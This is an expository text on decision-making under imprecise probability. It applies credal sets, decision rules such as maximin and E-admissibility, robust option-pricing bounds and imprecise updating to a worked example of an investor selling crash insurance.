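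### Complete ignorance and contamination

The vacuous model is the credal set that contains every distribution on the state space. Any event that is neither certain nor impossible has a probability interval from 0 to 1, and the lower expectation of an option is its worst payoff. In the example, the lower expectations are −50 for selling unhedged, −5 for selling hedged and 0 for abstaining.

Between the vacuous model and a single distribution lies the contamination model, which the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964. The modeller starts with a reference distribution P₀ and allows for a proportion ε of the probability to go anywhere:

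P = (1 − ε)P₀ + εR, where R is any distribution on the state space

*L*(*f*) = (1 − ε)E₀(*f*) + ε min *f*, *U*(*f*) = (1 − ε)E₀(*f*) + ε max *f*

E₀ is the expectation under P₀, and ε can be read as the probability that the source of P₀ is unreliable. Setting ε to 0 gives the single distribution P₀, and setting it to 1 gives the vacuous model.

Suppose the investor's reference distribution comes from years without a crash, so P₀ is 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and she sets ε to 0.05. The lower expectation is 0.95 × 0.7 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.835 for selling unhedged and 0.95 × 0.4 − 0.05 × 5 = 0.13 for selling hedged. These are the same as before because the crash is the worst state for both options. The upper expectations rise slightly, to 0.715 and 0.415, because the whole 5% in R may now fall on a calm year.

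When losses have no limit, the term min *f* makes the lower expectation minus infinity for every ε above zero. Someone who has sold a call option without owning the share, for example, can lose any amount, because the share price has no ceiling. The model therefore gives a small uncovered position the same lower expectation as a large one. In *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026) address this by using data to find a bounded region, the bulk, that very probably contains most of the distribution. Contamination may put its probability anywhere inside the bulk, and a separate assumption limits how much the remaining tail can contribute.

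This makes the calculation finite, but it still requires a judgement about crashes. The method sets aside *m* observations to choose the bulk, and the smallest tail probability it can certify with confidence 1 − δ is √(ln(2/δ)/(2*m*)). With 1,000 observations and 95% confidence, that is about 4.3%. A crash rarer than this could lie entirely in the tail, where the result depends on the assumption rather than on the data.

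The shape of the credal set matters as well as its size. Chen and colleagues compare contamination with a set formed by deleting up to a proportion ε of P₀ and rescaling the rest. If P₀ gives a crash no probability, neither does any distribution in that set, so the set offers no protection against a crash. With the investor's numbers, the worst case is deleting 5% from the calm years, which still gives her a comfortable lower expectation of 0.68 for selling unhedged.

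### Rules that pick one option

Hedging has a higher expectation than abstaining for every *p* in the investor's range, because the expectation from hedging, 0.4 − 5.4*p*, stays positive until *p* reaches about 7.4%. Selling unhedged has a higher expectation than hedging only if 0.7 − 50.7*p* > 0.4 − 5.4*p*, which means *p* must be below about 0.66%. Her range includes values above and below that figure, so she needs a rule for choosing when the best option depends on *p*.

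The maximin rule is to choose the option with the highest lower expectation, which here is hedging, at 0.13. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), gave the rule its standard justification by weakening independence, one of the usual axioms of rational choice. Independence requires that a person who likes two options equally still likes them equally after mixing each with the same third option.

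Ellsberg's urn shows why a reasonable person might reject independence. A player may consider a bet on black and a bet on yellow equally good, since each has a chance of winning between 0 and 2/3. If she tosses a fair coin to decide between them, her chance of winning is exactly 1/3, whatever the urn contains. Mixing the bet on yellow with itself in the same way just leaves her with the bet on yellow. Only the first mixture removes the uncertainty about her chances, so she has a reason to prefer it.

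Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore require independence only when the third option is a sure thing. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either one. A person satisfies these and some more conventional axioms exactly when she chooses as if she had a credal set and maximised her lowest expected utility across it. Like Savage's axioms, these require only consistency, so they don't determine which credal set the evidence supports.

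The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a less pessimistic rule, which weights the best case by a number α between 0 and 1 and the worst case by 1 − α. Applied to expectations, an option's score is

α*U*(*f*) + (1 − α)*L*(*f*)

With equal weights, selling unhedged scores −0.57, hedging 0.27 and abstaining 0. Selling unhedged wins only if α is above about 0.87.

In this example, using Hurwicz's rule amounts to choosing a value for *p*. No option improves as *p* rises, so a weight of α gives the same ranking as a crash probability of 0.05(1 − α). A weight of 0.8, for instance, is equivalent to a probability of 1%. Maximin leads to the same choice as being sure that *p* is 5%. This equivalence no longer holds when options have different worst cases. If the investor could also buy the insurance, maximin would require evaluating buying as if *p* were 0 and selling as if *p* were 5%, and no single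 distribution does both.

Under Savage's minimax regret rule, the investor chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret at each *p* is the gap between its expectation and the best expectation available at that *p*. The largest regret is 0.3 for hedging (when *p* is 0), 1.965 for selling unhedged (when *p* is 5%) and 0.7 for abstaining (when *p* is 0), so the investor hedges again.

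Awkwardly, under minimax regret, an option that the investor turns down can change her choice among the others. Suppose she could also sell four times as much insurance without a hedge. This would earn 2.8 on average if *p* were 0 and lose 7.34 if it were 5%. Its largest regret would be 7.47, so she would reject it. But its high earnings at *p* = 0 raise the largest regret of hedging to 2.4 and that of selling the original amount unhedged to only 2.1, so she should now sell the original amount unhedged instead of hedging.

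### Rules that may leave several

Some theorists prefer a rule that eliminates bad options and leaves the rest unranked when the evidence doesn't support a ranking. Walley's rule, maximality, rejects an option if another has a higher expectation under every distribution in the credal set. Option *g* therefore eliminates option *f* if *L*(*g* − *f*) > 0, where *L* is the lowest expectation across the set. For hedging minus abstaining, the lowest expectation is 0.13, so the rule rejects abstaining. For selling unhedged minus hedging, the expectation ranges from −1.965 to 0.3, so neither eliminates the other and both remain.

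Levi's rule, E-admissibility, keeps an option only if it is best under at least one distribution in the set. Selling unhedged is best when *p* is below 0.66% and hedging is best above that, while abstaining is never best, so the same two options remain.

The two rules always agree when there are only two options. They can differ when there are three or more, as a shortened version of an example from Troffaes shows. A coin's probability of heads is between 28% and 70%.

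| Bet | Heads | Tails | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 4 | 1.20 |
| Second | 3 | 2 | 2.28 |
| Third | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |

Neither of the other bets beats the third at every probability in the range, so maximality keeps it. But the third is never the best of the three. The first is worth the most if the probability of heads is below 40%, and the second is worth the most if it is above. At exactly 40%, both are worth 2.4, which is more than the third. E-admissibility therefore rejects the third bet, while maximin selects it.

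A person who can randomise has another reason to reject it. If she takes the first bet with probability 20% and the second with probability 80%, her average payoff is 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails. Someone using maximin can also get this average if she includes such mixtures among her options.

A cruder rule, interval dominance, rejects an option only if its upper expectation is below the lower expectation of another. It can retain options that are clearly worse. Suppose a second dealer offers a hedge that leaves the investor with 0.5, −2.5 and −4.9 in the three states. Its expectation runs from −0.055 to 0.20, which overlaps with the first hedge's 0.13 to 0.40, so interval dominance keeps both. But the first hedge's expectation is higher by 0.2 − 0.3*p*, which is positive for every *p* in the range. Interval dominance misses this because it compares the two ranges without requiring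 *p* to be the same for both hedges.

Interval dominance is faster to compute than maximality. For 1,000 plans, it takes 2,000 calculations of a lower or upper expectation, whereas comparing every pair for maximality takes 999,000. Troffaes suggests using interval dominance as a first screen, since it never removes an option that maximality or E-admissibility would keep. Under all three rules, but not under maximin, the list of acceptable options never gets longer as the credal set shrinks. Maximin usually names a single option even when the modeller knows nothing, so a reader can't tell from its answer alone how much evidence supports it.

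### The charge of paralysis

Suppose the investor gives up her 5% limit and lets *p* be anything from 0 to 1. Her model isn't completely vacuous, because she still knows the ratio of calm years to ordinary falls. But the crash now determines the lower expectations, which become −50 for selling unhedged, −5 for hedging and 0 for abstaining.

| Rule | *p* from 0 to 5% | *p* from 0 to 100% |
|---|---|---|
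| Maximin | Hedge | Abstain |
| Hurwicz, equal weights | Hedge | Abstain |
| Minimax regret | Hedge | Abstain |
| Maximality | Sell unhedged or hedge | Any of the three |
| E-admissibility | Sell unhedged or hedge | Any of the three |

Critics say that imprecise probability leads to paralysis, and the table shows two forms of it. Maximality and E-admissibility give the investor no guidance. Maximin gives her an answer, but it hardly depends on anything else she knows. Even if the hedged sale earned 100 million in every year without a crash, its lower expectation would still be −5 and she would still abstain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the general charge of paralysis to Jon Williamson, who argued in 2010 that people cannot decide between bets they cannot compare, and that this reveals a flaw in the underlying theory of belief.

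Walley answered that a vacuous model represents complete ignorance and shouldn't be expected to be useful in practice, but that a nearly vacuous one can be. The insurance example supports him, since any upper limit below 7.4% is enough to make hedging better than abstaining. The investor can leave open whether *p* is nearer 1% or 5%, but she has to rule out 10%. Walley's answer doesn't help someone who has no grounds for doing so.

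Others accept that options can be incomparable and don't see this as a flaw. Levi, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, wrote that refusing to give a number may come from "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence doesn't justify one. On this view, incomparability differs from indifference. If the investor were indifferent between hedging and abstaining, an extra dollar for abstaining would make her prefer it. With *p* anywhere from 0 to 1, the options remain incomparable even with the extra dollar, because hedging is still better under some distributions and abstaining under others. This describes her state of mind fairly, but she still has to choose between them.

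*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) divides the decision into two stages. In the first, a person accepts only the preferences she could prove to others, which are those that hold under every distribution in her credal set. The economist Truman Bewley had earlier proposed this unanimity rule, which leaves many pairs of options unranked. In the second stage, she completes the ranking because she has to choose. If she prefers a sure payoff unless she can prove that the uncertain one is at least as good, and her preferences meet some further consistency conditions, her completed ranking follows the maximin rule. The investor with a 5% limit can prove that hedging is at least as good as abstaining, but the investor without a limit cannot, so she keeps her money.

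Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that this much caution is extreme, and mention that the second stage could use a smaller credal set than the first. For example, the investor might call a claim proven only if it holds for every *p* up to 20%, but make her final choice by maximin with a limit of 5%. This would let her hedge, but she would also have to justify the second limit, and Gilboa and colleagues concede that even what counts as hard evidence is "ultimately a subjective matter".

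If a rule leaves two plans open, software can also pass the choice to a person. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study a robot that can act, do nothing or defer to a human whose preferences it is trying to learn. They argue that people forced to choose between options they can't compare may choose differently the next time, and so look less rational to the robot than they are. They propose letting people leave options unranked. Their robot is uncertain about what a human wants rather than about a crash, so the mathematical results don't carry over directly. Deferring to a person would still work in the insurance example. The program could report that hedging and selling unhedged both remain, and that the choice depends on whether *p* is above 0.66%. The person would then know what to investigate,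 even if she couldn't settle it.

Maximin favours inaction only when inaction is safe. Suppose the investor had already sold some insurance, so that abstaining now would cost her 6 million in a crash, while hedging would limit her total loss to 5 million as before. With *p* anywhere from 0 to 1, under maximin she would hedge. Abstaining looks safe in the original example because its payoff is zero in every state, which is often untrue of doing nothing.

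A cautious decision rule can miss a certain gain when choices come one after another. In 2010 the philosopher Adam Elga described two bets, offered in sequence, on a coin of unknown bias. Bet A loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, while bet B wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. If the probability of heads can be anything from 0 to 1, each bet has a lower expectation of −$10. A person who applies maximin to each bet separately therefore refuses both, although accepting both would earn her $5 however the coin lands.

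Elga concluded that no decision rule for imprecise probabilities could forbid refusing both bets, and that credences should therefore be precise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other philosophers found a rule that does forbid it, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. Maximin also gives the right answer if the person thinks ahead. She knows that once she holds bet A, she will accept B because it guarantees her $5. Accepting A therefore leads to a sure $5, while refusing it leads to $0, so she accepts A. Planning ahead does not solve every problem of this kind. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), a review of decision rules, reports that the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued for E-admissibility over maximin when decisions come in sequence.

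### The choices that remain

With a credal set, the investor doesn't have to give one number for *p*, but she still has to make other judgements. She has to decide which states to include, and her nine-to-one ratio of calm years to ordinary falls is a precise probability that could be wrong. The 5% limit is also a precise number, and a critic can ask why it isn't 5.1%. That change would make no difference here, because maximin recommends hedging for any limit between about 0.66% and 7.4%. The exact limit would matter only near one of those thresholds.

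The payoffs matter just as much. With her 5% limit, hedging has a positive lower expectation only if she loses less than 7.6 million in a crash. The table uses a loss of 5 million, which would be far too low if the hedge failed.

The investor is also responsible for choosing the decision rule, which the evidence about crashes doesn't determine. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020) observes that people often choose a combination of uncertainty model and decision rule because it is familiar, convenient or quick to compute. With equal Hurwicz weights, the investor hedges. With the same credal set and payoffs, she would sell unhedged if she put nine-tenths of the weight on the best case.

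## What happens to an option price when volatility and crashes have no probability?

An option seller who cannot justify a single volatility can state limits for it instead, as the investor in the insurance example did for the probability of a crash. These limits give her a lowest and a highest price for the option. The gap between the two prices is manageable if the share price moves continuously, but if it can jump, the gap may become so wide that the two prices are useless to her.

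### A band of volatilities

The uncertain volatility model appeared in two 1995 papers, *Pricing and Hedging Derivative Securities in Markets with Uncertain Volatility* by Avellaneda, Levy and Paras and *Uncertain volatility and the risk-free synthesis of derivatives* by Lyons. It keeps the continuous share price of Black and Scholes but lets volatility vary in any way within a band from σ_min to σ_max. It doesn't require probabilities for the volatilities inside the band. Avellaneda and colleagues suggest taking the limits from the extremes of past volatility or of current implied volatilities, and describe the band as a confidence interval for future volatility.

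A superhedge is a trading strategy that ends up worth at least as much as the option's payoff on every path the model allows. The superhedging price is the smallest sum that pays for one. In a model with a single distribution, a hedger may ignore any set of paths of probability zero. With a band of volatilities, no single distribution determines which paths she may ignore, so *Super-replication with nonlinear transaction costs and volatility uncertainty* (2014) requires the hedge to work on every path whose volatility stays within the band.

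If volatility can be anywhere from 10% to 40%, the superhedging price of the earlier one-year call, with the share and the strike at $100 and no interest, is $15.85. The same reasoning from the buyer's side gives a lowest price of $3.99. If the call sold for $17, a seller could hedge it for $15.85 and keep at least $1.15 on every path. If it sold for $3, a buyer could lock in about 99 cents. Between $3.99 and $15.85, neither side has a sure profit, and the model doesn't narrow the range further.

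These two prices are a lower and an upper expectation. They are the smallest and largest expected payoffs over all distributions in which the volatility stays inside the band and the share earns the interest rate on average (El Jerrari, 2020, *Robust option pricing*).

The highest price depends heavily on the upper limit of the band. Implied volatility reached about 150% after the 1987 crash, and extending the band that far raises the highest price to $54.67. But volatility rarely stays so high for a year. According to *Online Trading Algorithms and Robust Option Pricing* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Mansour, 2006), Per Mykland showed in 2000 that a seller can instead assume a limit on the average volatility over the option's life. Ten trading days at 150% and the rest of the year at 20% average about 36% (averaging the squares, which is what matters for the hedge). A 40% limit on the average therefore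 allows for such a spike, and the highest price is still $15.85. The result requires the share price to move continuously.

### Which end of the band is worse?

The price of a plain call curves upwards at every share price, so a hedged seller loses more when the share is more volatile. Her worst case is therefore always 40% volatility, and she can use the ordinary Black-Scholes formula with that figure. The buyer's worst case is always 10%. *Good Deal Hedging and Valuation under Combined Uncertainty about Drift and Volatility* (2017) notes that the same rule holds for plain puts.

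A spread of two calls is harder to price. Suppose the seller has sold a call with a strike of $100 and owns one with a strike of $120. At expiry, her net payment is the amount by which the share price exceeds $100, up to $20. Before expiry, the spread's value curves upwards when the share price is low and downwards when it is high. Where it curves downwards, a hedged seller gains from movement, so her worst case is a calm market.

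Her highest price *W* therefore has to satisfy an equation in which the volatility depends on the curvature:

∂*W*/∂*t* + ½σ\*²*S*² ∂²*W*/∂*S*² + *rS* ∂*W*/∂*S* − *rW* = 0

σ\* = σ_max where ∂²*W*/∂*S*² > 0, and σ\* = σ_min where ∂²*W*/∂*S*² < 0

This is the Black-Scholes-Barenblatt equation, which replaces the fixed volatility in the Black-Scholes equation with σ\*. The two equations are identical if the band has no width. Swapping the two ends of the band gives the equation for the lowest price, which protects a buyer.

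El Jerrari shows why the hedge works. The seller charges *W* and always holds ∂*W*/∂*S* shares. If the actual volatility at time *t* is σ_t and there is no interest, she finishes with the payoff plus a surplus of

∫ ½(σ\*² − σ_t²) *S*² (∂²*W*/∂*S*²) d*t*

Where the curvature is positive, σ\* is the highest volatility in the band, so neither factor is negative. Where the curvature is negative, σ\* is the lowest, so neither factor is positive. The product is therefore never negative, and neither is the surplus, as long as σ_t stays in the band. If σ_t rises above the band where the curvature is positive, or falls below it where the curvature is negative, the same formula gives her loss.

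With a constant volatility, the spread costs $3.84 at 10% and $6.66 at 40%, and no volatility in between gives a higher price. But $6.66 is too little to protect the seller, because the spread is worth a little over $10 if the share has a volatility of 40% whenever it trades below $116 and 10% whenever it trades above. The large moves below $116 give the share a chance to climb, and the small moves above $116 tend to keep it there.

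She could instead find the worst case for each call separately and charge $15.85 − $0.15 = $15.70. That price is safe but higher than the true superhedging price, because it assumes that the same share has a volatility of 40% for one call and 10% for the other. El Jerrari finds the superhedging price by working backwards from maturity through a tree of share prices, using the worse end of the volatility band at each point. Avellaneda and colleagues recommend pricing a portfolio as a whole because this gives the lower price.

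Hedging with other options can also narrow the range, as Avellaneda and Paras proposed in *Managing the Volatility Risk of Portfolios of Derivative Securities* (1996). In the simplest case, a dealer who has to supply the $100 call finds an identical one on the market at $7.97. She can buy it and pass on its payoff, so she needs $7.97 instead of $15.85, whatever the volatility turns out to be, as long as the seller pays what is owed.

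### What jumps do to the bounds

Everything so far assumes that the share price never skips a value. The simplest way to see the effect of a jump is to suppose that the seller can trade only once, before it happens. Baptiste, Carassus and Lépinette (2018), in *Pricing without martingale measure*, show that the superhedging price over one period depends only on which share prices are possible. For a call, the seller draws a straight line between the payoffs at the lowest and highest possible prices and reads off its height at today's price. If the share can fall by at most a fraction *a* and rise by at most a fraction *b*, the $100 call costs

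100*ab*/(*a* + *b*)

and she holds *b*/(*a* + *b*) shares.

| Largest fall | Largest rise | Shares held | Superhedging price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 0.50 | $12.50 |
| 50% | 100% | 0.67 | $33.33 |
| 100% | 900% | 0.90 | $90.00 |
| 100% | no limit | 1 | $100.00 |

In the first row, she charges $12.50, borrows $37.50 and buys half a share. If the share rises to $125, her half is worth $62.50, which repays the loan and covers the $25 she owes on the call. If it falls to $75, her half is worth $37.50, which just repays the loan, and she owes nothing on the call. If it falls to $60, which she had ruled out, her half is worth $30 and she is $7.50 short of repaying the loan.

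Trading more often doesn't help in the last row. If she holds less than a whole share, a large enough upward jump will cost her more than she has. If she has borrowed anything, she can't repay it when the share falls to zero. Her only safe strategy is to buy the share outright for $100 and hold it until the option expires. The upper bound on the call's price is therefore $100, which is useless because a call is obviously never worth more than the share. The lowest price is zero, which is equally uninformative.

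*On the range of options prices* (Eberlein and Jacod, 1997) proves a similar result for a broad class of models in which the share price moves only by jumps. It starts from one distribution and considers every pricing distribution that rules out riskless profits and agrees with the first about which events are possible. The resulting call prices fill the whole interval from max(*S*₀ − *K*e^(−*rT*), 0) to *S*₀, where *S*₀ is today's share price. In the example, the call price could be anything between $0 and $100.

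A pricing distribution has to give the share the right average, but it can still be extreme. Suppose the share will be worth $100,000 with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and nothing otherwise. Its average value is the required $100, and the call is worth $99,900/1,000 = $99.90. Eberlein and Jacod's proof uses a less crude version, in which a near-total collapse becomes very likely and the price climbs steeply if the collapse doesn't come.

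Their conditions are that the share can lose almost any proportion of its value at once and that it makes infinitely many small jumps in any period. A model they cite for its good fit to financial data meets both conditions, so describing price movements more accurately can make an option's price less certain. They had hoped that the range might match the gap between real buying and selling prices. They concluded instead that ruling out riskless profits isn't enough to value an option, as Naik and Lee had concluded for options on the whole market.

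DeMarzo and colleagues add limits on the path instead. They allow any path, including one with jumps, on which no single return exceeds *M* in size and the squared returns add up to less than *Q*. They hedge with a trading rule that moves money towards the share after it rises and towards cash after it falls. Suppose the rule turns $100 into at least $80 and at least 80% of the final share price. Starting with $125, it would produce at least $100 and at least the full share price. A seller who puts up $25 and borrows the other $100 can repay the loan and still cover the call on every permitted path, so the call can't be worth more than $25.

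They compare their results with Black-Scholes for *M* = 10% and *Q* = 0.0225, which corresponds to a volatility of 15%. At a strike of $100, the Black-Scholes price is $5.98, while the formula for their simple rule gives an upper bound of $21.90. They report that the cost of the best possible hedge is very close to the Black-Scholes price, so most of the gap between the two figures in this case comes from the simple rule being an inefficient hedge.

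They also explicitly treat any path outside the limits as impossible. The fall of 22.6% on 19 October 1987 was more than twice their *M*, and its square, 0.051, was more than twice their *Q* for the entire life of the option. A larger *M* and *Q* would allow for that day but widen the bound, and the seller would still need some reason to believe that nothing worse could happen.

### Option prices from a game

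Shafer and Vovk (2001) derive option prices without a probability distribution for the share price. They describe a game between two players, Investor and Market. In each round until the option matures, Investor chooses what to hold, then Market chooses how prices move. The option's price is the money Investor needs at the start to reproduce its payoff however Market plays.

According to Shafer and Vovk, Black and Scholes used the random walk both to limit how wildly the price can move and to make the sum of many squared moves predictable. Shafer and Vovk turn the limit into a rule that Market must follow in their game. They think the second use is the weak point of the Black-Scholes method, since real hedgers trade perhaps once a day and have too few moves to average. They replace it with a security they call the variance derivative, which pays the square of the share's return each day until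 the option matures. Investor puts the market price of this security, *D*, into the Black-Scholes formula in place of σ²*T*. With *D* at 0.04, the call costs the familiar $7.97.

The seller of that call would hold about 99 variance derivatives as well as her 0.54 shares. On a day when the share moves by 1.26%, she loses about 1.6 cents to the curvature of the option's price, and the derivatives pay her about the same. On a day like the 1987 crash, her loss would be $5.07, and the derivatives would pay 99 × $0.051, which is almost the same amount. The match is close because her loss on this call happens to be nearly proportional to the square of the move. Someone who had sold a call with a strike far above the share price would hold hardly any variance derivatives, and a jump past the strike could ruin her. Even when the payout matches the loss, whoever sold the derivatives has to find the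 money to pay all the holders on the same day.

Their general result therefore still needs a rule against large jumps. Shafer and Vovk acknowledge that "The market can do what it wants", and add that Market may well break the rule if Investor and others stake enough money, which recalls the fears about portfolio insurance in 1987. The later paper *A game-theoretic derivation of the √dt effect* (Vovk and Shafer, 2018) shows that a trader could make money without risk from a price much smoother or much rougher than a random walk, unless the price hardly moves or becomes extremely large. This gives traders a reason to correct such prices, but a crash can still happen first.

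The mathematician Shige Peng built a theory of nonlinear expectation with the upper expectation as its starting point. Unlike ordinary expectations, the upper expectation of a sum can be smaller than the sum of the upper expectations, as it was for the spread of two calls. Peng's counterpart of the normal distribution has a variance that can lie anywhere in a band. *Backward stochastic differential equations under super linear G-expectation and associated Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equations* (2010) applies the theory to option pricing and again derives the Barenblatt equation. Peng's approach makes general results easier to prove, but a modeller still has to supply the variance band.

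### How wide are the bounds in practice?

Comparing these bounds with market prices has limited value as a test, because the bounds must contain any prices used to set them. El Jerrari priced 35 calls and 35 puts on Apple shares with a volatility band chosen to contain the implied volatilities of traded options. A plain option's price rises with volatility, so any option whose implied volatility lies inside the band must have a market price inside the bounds.

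*Empirical Analysis of the Model-Free Valuation Approach* (2025) is a better test. It uses the prices of traded options on seven of the largest companies in the S&P 500 from 2018 to 2022 to calculate bounds for exotic derivatives, which have more complicated payoffs than plain calls and puts. It then compares the resulting hedges with what the derivatives would have paid, and concludes that the bounds may be tight enough to support trading decisions. This is encouraging, but data from seven very large companies over five years can't show much about rare events. The bounds also can't be calculated without market prices for other options.

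Evidence about how likely each path is doesn't make a superhedge cheaper. *Robust asset pricing and superhedging duality under model uncertainty* (2024) calculates the highest value of a two-month put that is consistent with limits on probabilities estimated from data. On average, superhedging the put cost about 30% more than this value. When the seller could not short shares, which is the natural way to hedge a put, superhedging cost nearly four times the corresponding value. The limits change the weights on the paths but remove none of them, so the hedge still has to work on every path. To offer a lower price, the seller must either exclude some paths from the model or accept a loss on them.

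In practice, sellers rule out price paths by estimating limits on price moves from past data. Baptiste and colleagues did this for the French CAC 40 index and tested the hedge for a call option on historical prices. In one version, the hedge fell short of the payoff 14.29% of the time. Trading costs aside, a superhedge can fall short only if the index moves outside the limits, so the estimated limits were too narrow about one time in seven.

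## How does an imprecise model learn from evidence?

A seller who estimates limits from past data needs a rule for how far the data may narrow them. Bayes' rule updates a single distribution. The standard rule for a credal set, which Walley called the generalised Bayes rule, applies Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set and keeps all the results.

Take the investor who puts the probability *p* of a crash between 0 and 5%. In December she hears only that the year has not been calm. Her distributions now give a crash the probability

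*p* / (*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*))

which is 0 when *p* is 0 and 0.05/0.145, or about 34%, when *p* is 5%. Her interval has gone from 0–5% to 0–34%.

### Learning from quiet years

Learning about *p* itself from a run of years requires an assumption that connects the years. Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model, which he published in 1996, assumes that their order carries no information, so only the counts matter. A Bayesian who assumes this and uses the most common kind of prior (a beta distribution, or a Dirichlet distribution when there are more than two outcomes) gives a crash next year the probability

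(*k* + *st*) / (*n* + *s*)

Here *k* is the number of crashes in *n* years, and *t* is the probability she gave a crash before seeing any data. The number *s* is the weight of that opinion in years. The prior works like *s* extra years of data, a share *t* of which had crashes. Walley fixes *s* and lets *t* take every value between 0 and 1, which gives the interval

*k*/(*n* + *s*) to (*k* + *s*)/(*n* + *s*)

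Before any data, the interval for the probability of a crash runs from 0 to 1. After *n* years without a crash, it runs from 0 to *s*/(*n* + *s*). With *s* = 2, 38 such years give an upper limit of 2/40, so the investor could have derived her 5% this way.

The Dow's record contains one fall as large as that of 1987 in about 130 years. With *s* = 2, the interval is 1/132 to 3/132, or roughly 0.8% to 2.3%, which lies entirely above 0.66%, the probability above which hedging is better than selling unhedged. Hedging is now better under every distribution in the set, so maximality and E-admissibility, which previously allowed both options, rule out selling unhedged.

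The choice of *s* determines how much evidence it takes to move the prior in the set that responds least to data. The interval has width *s*/(*n* + *s*), which falls to a half when *n* reaches *s*. Walley recommended 1 or 2, partly because the resulting intervals contain the answers that standard uninformative priors give. These include the answer from Laplace's rule of succession, (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 2.5% after 38 quiet years. Agreement with other methods is a sensible reason to use 1 or 2 as a default, but it doesn't show that either value suits stock markets.

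The choice of *s* can change the investor's decision. Hedging has a positive lower expectation only if *n* is more than 12.5 times *s*, which puts the upper limit below 7.4%; otherwise she abstains. After 38 quiet years, she would hedge if *s* is 2 but abstain if *s* is 4, because the upper limit is then 9.5%. She would also abstain if she used the usual one-sided 95% confidence limit for the same record, which is 7.6%, just above the threshold.

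The model has a practical advantage when the list of states keeps changing. After 38 years without a crash, a uniform prior gives a crash a probability of 1/41 if there are three states and 1/48 if there are ten, merely because the modeller has divided the other years more finely. Walley's interval for the crash is the same in both cases. However, the model assumes that the years are interchangeable, which is questionable given Lo and Mueller's doubts about long histories.

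### Belief inertia

If a modeller avoids choosing *s* by admitting every prior, her model stops learning, a problem philosophers call belief inertia. For every rate θ strictly between 0 and 1, the credal set then contains the distribution under which each year brings a crash with probability θ, independently of the others. Each of these distributions has a fixed rate, so after 38 quiet years it still gives a crash next year probability θ. The interval therefore remains 0 to 1, and even 38,000 quiet years wouldn't narrow it. Adding more distributions to the set wouldn't narrow it either.

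The distribution with a rate of 99% gave those 38 quiet years a probability of 10⁻⁷⁶. The standard rule ignores that low probability because it rescales each distribution separately.

The philosopher James Joyce accepted inertia in his 2010 defence of imprecise credences. He argued that learning requires some prior view of how the data should change one's beliefs, and that a person in complete ignorance has none. Walley's model avoids inertia by stopping short of complete ignorance. Before the data arrive, it allows any probability between 0 and 1 for a crash next year, but a fixed *s* limits how much weight its priors can have relative to the data.

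Other theorists discard distributions that predicted the evidence badly. If the investor drops every rate under which the record was less than a twentieth as likely as under the best rate, she keeps rates up to 7.6%, which matches the confidence limit. With a threshold of one-fifth, she keeps rates up to 4.1%. Her result can also change if she applies the threshold to each year separately instead of to the whole record. The one-twentieth threshold would then remove only rates above 95%. Both repairs work, but each needs a number that she can't get from the crash record.

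### Evidence that widens an interval

Sometimes the standard rule widens an interval whatever the evidence turns out to be. Seidenfeld and Wasserman called this effect dilation and analysed it in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (1993). Suppose a coin is tossed twice, and each toss has a probability of exactly 1/2 of landing heads, but the tosses may be connected in some unknown way. Let *j* be the probability that both land heads, which can be anything from 0 to 1/2. After the first toss, the probability of heads on the second becomes 2*j* if the first landed heads and 1 − 2*j* if it landed tails. In both cases, the probability of heads on the second toss has changed from exactly 1/2 to an interval from 0 to 1.

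The same thing happens with two markets that each have a 5% chance of crashing, if we don't know how the crashes are related. News that the first has crashed changes the probability for the second from 5% to anything between 0 and 100%. News that the first won't crash changes it to anything between 0 and about 5.3%.

Dilation can make someone prefer to avoid free information. Before the first toss, a maximin chooser would pay up to $50 for a ticket worth $100 if the second toss lands heads. After seeing the first toss, she would pay nothing for the ticket, whichever way the coin fell, so she would rather not look. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who maximises expected utility with a single distribution never has a reason to avoid free information.

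Defenders of imprecise probability reply that the wide interval is correct. The second toss had a known probability before the first result, but afterwards its probability depends on how the two tosses are connected, which is unknown. Seidenfeld and Wasserman also showed that dilation occurs only if the credal set allows both positive and negative dependence. If the investor knows that a crash in one market doesn't make a crash in the other less likely, the intervals become 5–100% after a crash and 0–5% after none. She still doesn't know how strong the connection is, but she knows whether each result is a reason to raise or lower her probability.

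### Abandoned plans

Evidence can also make a maximin chooser abandon her own plan. With Ellsberg's urn of 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones, she prefers the bet on black or yellow, which has a known 2/3 chance of winning, to the bet on red or yellow, whose chance could be as low as 1/3. Suppose that after the draw, but before she commits to a bet, she learns whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, the first bet wins only if the ball is black, and the second only if it is red. Among the balls that aren't yellow, the share of black ones can be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the share of red ones anything from 1/3 to 1. Because the lowest chance is now higher for red than for black, she switches to the bet she had rejected.

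Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, used problems like this to argue against treating Ellsberg's choices as rational, on the grounds that doing so means accepting an aversion to information or a sensitivity to sunk costs that most economists would call absurd. They suggested that people in the experiments misapply habits that serve them well when somebody can rig the odds.

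Marciano Siniscalchi replied in the same journal that a chooser can foresee that she will switch to red if she hears "not yellow", so she can commit to the first bet beforehand or ask not to be told. This behaviour is coherent, though it means that she may want to avoid information.

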